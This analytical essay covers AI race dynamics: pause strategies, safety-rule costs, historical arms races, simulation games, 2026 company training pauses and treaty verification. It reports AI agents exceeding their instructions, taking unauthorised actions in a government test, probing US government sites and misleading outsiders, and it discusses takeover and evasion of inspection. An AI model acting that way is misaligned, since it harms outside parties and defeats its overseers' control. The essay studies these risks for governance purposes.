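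A stop also carries the risk that somebody worse will win. One of StanislavKrym's readers imagined that things had roughly an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic built superintelligence quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival did. Let *x* be Anthropic's chance of a good outcome after a stop, and *q* the added chance that the stop lets the rival win. Stopping is then worthwhile if:

(1 − q) × x + q × 60% > 80%

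The stop would be worth a one-in-three risk of losing the race if it raised Anthropic's chance to 90%, but the risk would have to be below 5% if it raised the chance only to 81%. A developer should be willing to risk more of its lead the faster its work improves safety.

*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* questions the gap between the 80% and the 60%. If aligning an AI only requires another AI that is smart enough, any front-runner will do it, because none wants to lose control. If alignment is very hard, it makes no difference whose system escapes. This argument leaves out the case in between, where alignment is difficult but a careful developer has a better chance than a careless one.

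The post proposed that Anthropic stop capabilities work for three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify this and ask its competitors to join. The writer thought rivals could not catch up much in that time, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would be under great pressure to follow. One commenter replied that nobody would feel any safer now if Anthropic had stopped six months earlier. Another thought a company would send a weaker signal by stopping over vague worries and restarting without much progress than by holding back a model for a specific reason.

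### Why a six-week delay may postpone danger by three days

Anthropic took a much smaller step when it delayed pretraining by six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and security. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The two numbers differ because pretraining is only one source of progress. A company that delays pretraining can still invent better algorithms, improve the later stages of training, use its current models to write code, and run other experiments on the idle chips. When pretraining begins, the company has a better method than it would have had six weeks earlier, so it makes up most of the lost time.

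Other restrictions last longer or affect more of the work. One is a waiting period before a developer can use each new model for AI research. Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days as a legal requirement, and Anthropic is trying 14 days. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a limit on the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. The estimated delays are:

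| Restriction | Estimated delay | What it delays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, once | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
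| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About 1 year | Intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

A waiting period can delay progress by more than its own length because each model has to wait before it can help build the next. A cap slows all capabilities research at once, since nearly every experiment needs chips. Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing power to 19%. The share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for other research, including safety, from 4% to 11%, so the company would have more to sell while it slowed down. Even so, they think a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

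All of these figures come from one group's models, and Lifland stresses that the waiting-period estimates are medians of very wide ranges. Comparing the figures is more informative than relying on any single one. One developer may lose six weeks of progress in a "six-week pause" while another loses a few days.

In the announcement, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. That fairly describes how late the next model may be, but dangerous capabilities will be delayed by much less. Anthropic therefore also gave up very little of its lead, though it may still have gained a lot of safety. If its security staff needed more time to prepare before there were new weights to protect, they got the full six weeks.

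### What do precautions cost?

Some precautions cost very little. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimated in November 2025 how much American safety rules would reduce the country's advantage over China. He considered two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and a proposed federal law. They mostly require the largest companies to:

- publish a safety policy and the rules their models are meant to follow;
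- protect whistleblowers;
- test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, for example by hacking infrastructure or creating biological weapons;
- tell the government if the answer is yes, or if such an incident happens during testing.

Two nonprofits that ran similar tests had budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year. Alexander assumed that a big company would pay $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would make the real figure about ten times higher, or 1%. He allowed another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If training costs rise by 2%, a tenfold advantage in computing power becomes:

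10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8

Alexander also equates the tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. On that scale, a 2% increase in costs uses up only three to six days. He also considers the case where he is wrong by a factor of ten and there are ten such rules. Ten successive 10% increases would leave the United States with slightly less than a fourfold advantage, which he agrees might matter in a close race.

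The estimate covers finding and reporting problems, but hardly any of the work of fixing them. It leaves out stopping development, waiting before using a new model, and moving large amounts of computing power from capabilities to safety. It also leaves out replacing a powerful model with a weaker one that people can understand, as OpenBrain does when it gives up Agent-4 for Safer-1. These measures would reduce a lead far more. On Alexander's scale, a three-month stop by the United States alone would shrink a tenfold advantage to between 5.6 and 7.5. So he is right that the rules he lists wouldn't lose the race, but the 2% estimate doesn't include most of what making a superintelligence safe would take.

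Chip sales to China could shrink the United States' lead much more than safety rules would. Alexander's post cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Allowing direct sales of advanced chips could reduce the ratio to about 2. Controlling chips could therefore give a government more time for safety than testing would use up.

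Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power, rather than being a few months ahead in research. As AI does more of the research, extra chips let a country run more AI researchers and experiments at once. The United States might therefore be able to slow down, lose some of its lead in months, and regain it later. Parrack also considers what would happen if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips and America couldn't.

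The second possibility matters especially for a company that wants to stop alone, because American chips are divided among several competitors. In *AI 2027*, American companies together have seven times as much computing power as DeepCent, but OpenBrain has only twice as much until the government steps in. So even if all American companies could slow down together without losing the lead, one company might not be able to do so alone.

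### Should the laggard stop as well?

*Pause from behind losing heroically* proposes that the laggard stop first, reversing the usual plan. A laggard with no chance of winning can only choose between losing to a safer superintelligence and losing to a more dangerous one, so it should stop and prove that it has stopped. The front-runner can then stop too, because it no longer needs to hurry to win.

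The laggard should do this if:

- it can't catch up while both sides keep their present speeds;
- the front-runner won't slow down enough by itself to be overtaken;
- it would rather survive under the front-runner than have a misaligned AI take over;
- the first to reach a critical level of capability will control the world, so coming second brings no reward worth racing for.

Once the laggard stops, the front-runner should stop too if it would notice the laggard starting again, if it would still win after both restarted, and if no new method could let the laggard overtake it during the pause.

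Under these conditions, the laggard doesn't have to be sure that the front-runner will respond. If there is a 30% chance that the front-runner will stop, and stopping would reduce the risk of takeover by 10 percentage points, the laggard's decision reduces the risk by 3 points on average. The laggard gives up nothing, since it was going to lose anyway.

Real laggards usually have more to lose by stopping. A developer a few months behind has good reason to think it can catch up, as Google did with a single release in 2026, and a second-best AI is still worth a lot of money. The argument is also harder to apply when there are more competitors, because everyone except the front-runner has to stop. If the front-runner raced harder to convince the others they had lost, and they kept going anyway, the world would be more dangerous.

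The writer mostly withdrew the argument in a May 2026 note added to *Pause from behind losing heroically*, because takeoff might not be smooth enough for the two sides to respond to each other in this way, and because a short pause didn't seem nearly long enough to solve alignment. The second objection is weaker if the laggard stays stopped, since the front-runner can then pause for longer. For example, if a laggard is three years behind and alignment takes five years, the laggard can't win, but the front-runner can't finish the safety work within its lead. If the laggard stopped for two years, the lead would grow to the five years needed.

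## What do people do when they believe they are in a race?

A front-runner that uses its lead to work on safety, or a laggard that stops, has to do so while believing that somebody else is about to win. Game theorists make assumptions about how people respond to that belief. Past arms races, role-playing exercises and the recent conduct of AI companies offer more direct evidence, though each kind has serious gaps.

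### Racing against rivals who had stopped

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to start an atomic programme. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, attributes the change to fear of a German bomb. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy nucleus, and there seemed to be no reason Germany wouldn't stay ahead.

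Germany decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in June 1942. Its physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and its arms factories needed the workers and raw materials. The leading scientist, Werner Heisenberg, also couldn't rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The Manhattan Project, which produced its first chain reaction six months after that decision, continued for three years after Germany had dropped out of the race.

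Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, heard in the autumn of 1944 that there was no German programme left to deter, and he became the only scientist to resign. Officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why he was leaving, although one of Belfield's readers points out that the others at Los Alamos had the same information. In July 1945, two months after Germany's surrender, 70 scientists signed a petition asking the United States to use the bomb only if Japan refused to surrender. Secretary of State James Byrnes kept the petition from reaching President Truman.

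The missile gap of the late 1950s followed a similar course. Daniel Ellsberg, later a famous whistleblower, was a young analyst at RAND, a think tank that advised the Air Force. He had opposed nuclear weapons as a schoolboy, but he came to believe from secret estimates that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. He worked 70-hour weeks, and he declined to join the generous pension plan because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect.

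In 1961, the United States counted only four Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union could have built many more in the years when a surprise attack might have worked, but had chosen not to. Ellsberg concluded that he and his colleagues had been wrong about what Soviet leaders wanted as well as how many missiles they had, but the United States kept building its own.

Belfield adds two shorter examples, one of them a Soviet mistake:

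| Supposed gap | What the racing side believed | What was true | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1939–45 | Germany might get the bomb first | Germany gave up a crash programme in 1942 | The United States finished the bomb and used it on Japan |
| Bombers, 1954–57 | The Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers | It had 30 of its new bombers in 1956, and they couldn't reach the mainland United States | The United States expanded its fleet to over 2,500 |
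| Missiles, 1957–61 | The Soviet Union would have several hundred by 1960–61 | It had four | The United States built about 40 by 1961, then continued |
| Biological weapons, 1970s | The United States would cheat on the 1972 ban | President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969 | The Soviet Union ran the largest programme in history |

Belfield thinks that fear of Germany may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, and that the missile gap brought the missile build-up forward by about five years. These are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, but we know that the projects continued after the reasons for them had gone.

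One reader objected that Belfield was judging with hindsight. In 1939 nobody could rule out a Nazi monopoly on the bomb, so racing may have been the right decision. Belfield agrees, and says the mistake was continuing the projects after better information was available. Another reader objected to the choice of cases. American officials also underestimated a rival when they expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build its first bomb, and it took four. Belfield did not set out to count how often people overestimate a rival, so the examples can't show that mistaken races are more common than races that somebody should have joined sooner.

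Knowing whether a rival is racing could reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government sees a 50% chance that its rival is sprinting towards a dangerous technology. Losing to a sprinting rival would add 25 percentage points to the risk of disaster. Sprinting too would prevent that but add 10 points, whatever the rival was doing. If the government has to guess, it should sprint, because that adds 10 points, while holding back adds an average of 12.5. If it can find out first, it will sprint only half of the time, and the average added risk falls to 5 points. But this works only if the government finds out before it commits itself, or can still stop afterwards. In 1944 and 1961, the projects continued after the information arrived.

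Secrecy made the race harder to stop. The Army and Navy doubted that there was a missile gap, but the Air Force's view prevailed. When the 1961 estimate showed no gap, the government classified it above Top Secret, so people who might have objected to the race couldn't learn that its main justification was gone.

AI companies know much more about one another than Szilard knew about Germany, because they sell their models and publish test scores. It is much less clear how hard China's government is trying to reach superintelligence, or what it would do if America slowed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Bessent may be right, but there is reason to ask for evidence, because he is making a claim about intentions, which is what the missile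 planners got most wrong.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

People can play through an imaginary AI race many times, whereas historians can't rerun the Manhattan Project with different scientists. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024.

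Four teams play the roles of the American government, the Chinese government and two technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, every team chooses up to two policy actions, such as a treaty or a cyberattack, and decides which AI research to fund. Teams can keep any of this secret. A facilitator then works out what happens. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that builds it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

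A typical game had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 of the 43 included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to, and four games took place at AI companies. The facilitators describe how often things happened in words, without counts:

| Event | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies race one another when all research is public | Almost always |
| Governments race through companies they support | Most games |
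| Governments race each other directly | A large minority |
| The runner-up attacks to stop the front-runner | Quite a few games |
| Teams agree to slow down or build the technology together | A few games, commonly with cheating |
| A team delays deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns | Never |

The last row is the most striking because the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost every game. Many players already worried about AI safety, and those playing companies spent much of the game telling governments how much safety mattered. These company players then put most of their research into capabilities and looked for missing safety work at the end.

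In some games, the players paused before anyone had built a system that could win the game, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that these pauses often prevented catastrophe. Players seem to have found it easier to agree not to start the last stage of development than to give up a finished system. If real developers are similar, the plan of racing ahead and stopping just before the danger would require them to stop when they are least willing to.

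The games didn't usually end with one winner, because several teams often built the most advanced AI in the same final turn. Each team had to roll separately for safety, and one unsafe system was enough for a bad ending. The games therefore fit the pessimistic version of the urn argument, in which every extra project adds another chance of disaster.

Runners-up often attacked because they expected the winner to impose its values on them. After four years in the role, the facilitators were more worried about war. They were also less troubled by the idea of China winning, provided that both sides had first agreed to respect each other's independence. They thought the danger came partly from what the loser expected to lose, which corresponds to enmity in the race models.

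Several features of the game would make racing and cheating more common than in real life. The designers made AI progress deliberately fast and let companies get ahead of governments that didn't act early. After teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each one whether it wanted to comply or cheat, which may have given some players the idea of cheating. Players also didn't risk losing a real country or company, and teams had no reputation to protect after the last turn.

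The games are also weak evidence of how often players choose to delay. The three facilitators designed the game and wrote the study themselves, and they filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. The players were mostly young, well-educated Europeans and Americans, so Westerners were usually guessing how Chinese leaders would behave. Even if each of the 43 games had offered one clear chance to delay and the players had always refused, that result would be consistent with players delaying up to 7% of the time.

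In a controlled experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han avoided some of these problems by testing a simple race game with no treaties, inspectors or speeches about safety. Players responded more to an opponent's unsafe moves than to an increase in risk, which supports the facilitators' impression that people in a race watch their rivals more closely than the danger. But the players had no way to agree to slow down, so the experiment can't show how often such an agreement would last.

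### Rules that loosen when a rival moves first

AI companies have safety frameworks, which are written policies on how to test models and what safeguards dangerous ones need. Some of these policies cover what the company may do if a rival is less careful. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

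Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that it might adopt some measures only if other developers adopted similar ones. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

These clauses make some sense for misuse. If criminals can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, another company protects few people by refusing. The clauses make much less sense for loss of control. A second poorly controlled system adds another chance of disaster even if the first is already running, so a company could do a lot of harm by applying a clause written for misuse to misaligned AI.

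The clauses permit actions that a company might never take, so testing times are better evidence of what companies actually do. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models for serious risks, instead of the months it had once given them. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That may be true for faults that automated tests can find, but it is less reassuring for faults that testers discover only after weeks of using a model. A company that fears falling behind also has a motive to believe that shorter tests are good enough.

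### Companies that ask for limits

In July 2026, employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement that accepts much of the "best case looks like worst case" argument. Its 1,386 signatories include Dario Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It adds that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

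The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, so that slowing down would be an option, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that no actor was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would make it common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He hoped that the companies would start designing the mechanisms before the government did.

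Common knowledge matters in an assurance game because cooperation depends on trust. After July, a company's leaders could no longer assume that nobody at a rival shared their worries. But signing requires no sacrifice, so a signature doesn't show that anyone would keep to a slowdown. Several of the signatories also decide how fast their companies go, so when they say that competition prevents a slowdown, they are partly describing their own decisions.

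Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued for slowing down because of AI's growing ability to build its successors and because of the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators whether or not anyone else did. The speed limits in Amodei's plan depend on other companies' cooperation, and some of the limits also need help from governments because agreements between competitors can be illegal.

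A few days before the essay appeared, two of his researchers had publicly warned of the danger. Curi and colleagues report that one of them, Jacob Coxon, announced that he was leaving Anthropic, saying that both it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but wasn't clearly on track to align a superintelligence. Hubinger stayed at the company. Coxon left because the race was real, unlike Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project because there turned out to be no race.

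In his November essay, Amodei explains why a company that fears a race should take part in one. In his "Race to the Top" strategy, Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and researchers choose to work there because of it. Amodei asks them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He insists that the strategy doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

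But Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore racing towards both superintelligence and better safety, and drawing its rivals into both races. If the best safety practices are still far too weak for superintelligence, as Mowshowitz believes, improving them by speeding up the field is a poor trade, especially since a company in second place can also set a good example.

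One part of Amodei's essay still relies on the argument that a careful developer should win the race. He calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to lead other American companies by example and to stay ahead of China. A company that does both can slow down only as much as its lead over China allows.

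Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects that included alignment. The AI Futures Project thinks the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Moving the employees may matter more, because they won't automatically return to frontier work when the delay ends.

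OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The thresholds could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

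Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Without a number, nobody can tell whether the limit would ever stop OpenAI from doing something it wants to do. They also argue that the rules must be shared so that careful companies aren't left behind. This is premise 4, and many people regard OpenAI as one of the reasons it is true.

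Critics doubt that such appeals are sincere. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, posted in September that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI earlier in 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he thought Amodei really wanted to continue at full speed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. A company can best answer this suspicion by slowing down to its own disadvantage.

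### Did anyone really slow down?

OpenAI and Anthropic held back at least some of their training four times in the second half of 2026:

| Company | What it held back | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some training | Two weeks | The Hugging Face incident |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents, including unauthorised actions by a model during a British government test |
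| OpenAI, September | Training of its latest models | Until it was confident of additional safeguards | Agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of alignment and security |

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports the two summer pauses, and *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports the September one. So competition does not make slowing down impossible. The pauses are also stronger evidence than the July statement, because an idle training run costs money. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", though it hasn't given a figure.

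The pauses are a problem for the basic race model, in which bitter rivals who are almost level take no precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level in the autumn, with Google close behind, and both stopped some of their work anyway. They must have thought that a few weeks would not decide the race, that stopping had some benefit, or that the danger was worse than falling behind.

All three explanations are plausible. If a few weeks don't decide the race, companies can keep making small delays unless the race gets closer or faster. If stopping benefits them, they will do it voluntarily, but only as long as customers, staff and investors reward it. A company would make a long and expensive stop only if the last explanation is right.

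There is some evidence that a company can benefit from pausing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced the November delay. The company had gone public only eleven days before, after raising $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's share price proves little, since investors may have decided that six weeks was too short to matter. But the rise doesn't look like the punishment that a company in a winner-take-all race would expect. Nolan also describes the two companies as apparently competing to look more attuned to safety, while taking care not to slow so much that customers leave.

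Three of the four pauses followed incidents at the company that paused, so those three may have been meant more to fix the company's own problems than to slow down for the good of the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic needed to find out why their agents had attacked or misled people outside the company, partly because they had to sell those agents to customers. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of restraint, since Amodei says that nothing had gone wrong.

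Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called the summer pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". If a company decides for itself when to pause and when it has paused long enough, its rivals have nothing they can rely on. OpenAI's condition for resuming in September, for example, was its own confidence. Two companies paused within weeks of each other in the summer, but each was responding to its own incidents rather than to the other's pause, so the timing doesn't point to an assurance game.

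The pauses have been short, which fits the claim that rivals can't slow down for long. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI's summer pause lasted two weeks and Anthropic's several weeks, and Anthropic has so far announced a delay of at least six weeks for its next model. A developer with a three-month lead that stops for six weeks loses at most half of it. None of the companies in the table was clearly behind, so we can't infer from the pauses what a laggard would do. Most of the larger steps the companies propose, such as speed limits and capability thresholds, would begin only once others had agreed to them.

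The evidence therefore counts against the claim that a careful developer must always be as fast as a careless one. It doesn't show whether any developer would stop for as long as alignment might need, which could be years. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". A two-week pause doesn't solve the problem he describes.

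Anthropic's delay could still become a better test. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei is willing to postpone the training again if necessary. Suppose that OpenAI or Google releases a clearly better model before January, and Anthropic's own evaluators, who now have employee-level access, say its new safeguards aren't ready. If Anthropic waits, it will have put its safety standard above its place in the race. If it starts training anyway, the six-week delay will look like one that did little to threaten its position.

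## Could a slower cooperative path hold, and would it be safer?

AI companies have shown that they can pause for weeks without an agreement. If alignment takes years, they will need one that covers both China and the United States. Several groups have worked out what such an agreement could contain and how each side could check the other's compliance.

### Ways to slow down

The mildest design is Amodei's plan for pacing, which starts by placing outside evaluators in each company, moves on to speed limits agreed by companies in democratic countries, and ends with talks with authoritarian governments. Evaluators from organisations such as METR would examine the training process as well as the finished models, and would report incidents. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. The three steps can overlap, but the evaluators matter most at the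 start, because nobody can rely on a speed limit without a way to check that companies are following it.

In November, Amodei added principles for an American law, including mandatory testing and the waiting period for new models. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips while it negotiates with China. Lifland supports most of this but would rather cap the computing power companies use for research. Amodei would block models that reach a dangerous level of capability without matching safeguards. Lifland expects endless disputes over which models those are, because the science of risk assessment is immature.

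AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, starts with governments instead of companies. The United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Under Plan A, AI continues to improve, but slowly. The two governments restrict dangerous research on algorithms and leave the chip industry in place. A blogger, in *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, describes the result as "a compute treaty" that replaces voluntary promises by AI companies.

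Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. If the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race regardless, the fallback, Plan B, is for America to resume as slowly as it can without losing the race, while looking for ways to slow China down. The government would need to know how far behind China is, and current estimates range from three to nine months.

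The AI Futures Project calls a full halt Plan S. The plan comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing models. The coalition would lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on a superintelligence.

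Scher and colleagues set limits on training by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes:

| Operations used in training | Rule under Plan S |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the rule would have prohibited it.

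A government can also slow a rival without the rival's consent. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage its project, perhaps with covert cyberattacks at first and with strikes on its data centres if those fail. Every state expects this, so none tries. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

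Deterrence works best when everyone can recognise the forbidden act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a training run that will produce a superintelligence may look much like the one before it. A government may therefore act too late if it waits for proof, or bomb an ordinary commercial project if it acts on suspicion. The victim can also start again, because sabotage destroys machines but leaves the algorithms and the researchers. States that fear sabotage have a reason to bury or hide their data centres, which would make any later agreement harder to check.

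| Design | Who has to agree | What happens to AI progress | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's three steps | Companies first, China last | Slows somewhat | American companies can slow only as much as their lead over China allows |
| Plan A | The United States and China | Slows, with superintelligence around 2040 | Both governments have to act within a few years |
| Plan B | Nobody | As slow as the American lead permits | It is still a race |
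| Plan S | Nearly every country | Stops, possibly for decades | It gives up the benefits of better AI and requires intrusive inspections |
| Threats of sabotage | Nobody | Stops whenever a rival feels threatened | It can lead to war |

### What can inspectors count?

Chips are the easiest thing to count, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and only a few companies can make them. Under Plan S, officials would track each new chip from the factory. They would look for existing ones through sales records, power consumption, intelligence work, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, in one place outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

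Inspectors would at first need regular physical access to the monitored chips to tell whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Software that reports on a chip's activity remotely is at an early stage, and an owner could decline to install it. Asking countries to declare their own chips wouldn't be enough either. Scher and colleagues expect America and China each to assume that the other is hiding some.

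The limit of 16 makes more sense after some arithmetic. Assume that each H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its theoretical maximum, and that it draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and the cooling:

| Hidden H100s | Cost | Power | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 22 kW | 4 years | 400 years |
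| 1,000 | $31 million | 1.4 MW | 23 days | 6 years |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 14 MW | 2 days | 8 months |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 140 MW | 6 hours | 23 days |

Sixteen chips would need four years to break the training ban, so inspectors can ignore a group that small. But 1,000 chips could break it within a month and would fit in one ordinary building, so inspectors would have to look for groups of that size. A site with 100,000 chips would use as much electricity as a small city, and a foreign intelligence service would have a good chance of noticing it. A cheater could link many groups of 16 over the internet, but this would slow the training and give inspectors more buildings and people to find.

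Algorithms are much harder to monitor, because a better training method needs no factory and one person can carry it across a border. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today will need only 10²² after 4.2 years, and nobody would be monitoring training runs of that size. If AI has raised the rate to sixfold a year, the same drop would take only 2.6 years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by about as much as two years of typical progress.

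Plan S therefore restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they think limits on chips would fail without it. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Governments would interview these researchers, gather intelligence on their work and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

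Some research would evade such a ban, but the ban wouldn't have to be perfect. If it cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.3-fold, the training rule would last about 18 years instead of 4. The ban would also need exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars, and researchers could disguise some general work as exempt.

Intentions are even harder to check. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, therefore includes a presumption that anyone who carries out unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's limits is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would then have to prove only that someone had broken these measurable limits, not what that person hoped to create.

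### How long could a cheat stay hidden?

Nobody knows, because no such inspectorate exists. The effect of better inspection is easier to work out. Suppose that inspectors have the same chance of finding a secret project every month:

| Monthly chance of detection | 10,000 chips stay hidden for the 8 months they need | 1,000 chips stay hidden for the 6 years they need |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | About 2% |
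| 10% | 43% | Below 0.1% |
| 20% | 17% | Practically 0 |

These figures are for 10²⁶ operations. The comparison overstates the inspectors' chances of catching a small project, which is harder to find than a large one and would have a lower monthly chance of detection. But inspectors still benefit from time, because a cheat has to choose between a large project that is easy to notice and a small one that has to stay secret for years.

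The table counts only one successful training run. A real project would also need computing power for experiments and would have to recruit specialists whom governments were watching. It would end up with one large model, which would be far from superintelligence unless it could do most of the remaining research itself.

That exception is becoming more important. In a November 2025 paper, Scher and colleagues propose stopping before anyone trains an AI that can automate AI research, because once one exists, inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. A cheat with a stolen model could skip much of the training and run thousands of AI researchers on hidden chips. By the autumn of 2026, METR thought AI was responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so Plan S would now need stricter controls on the use of existing models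 than it would have a year earlier.

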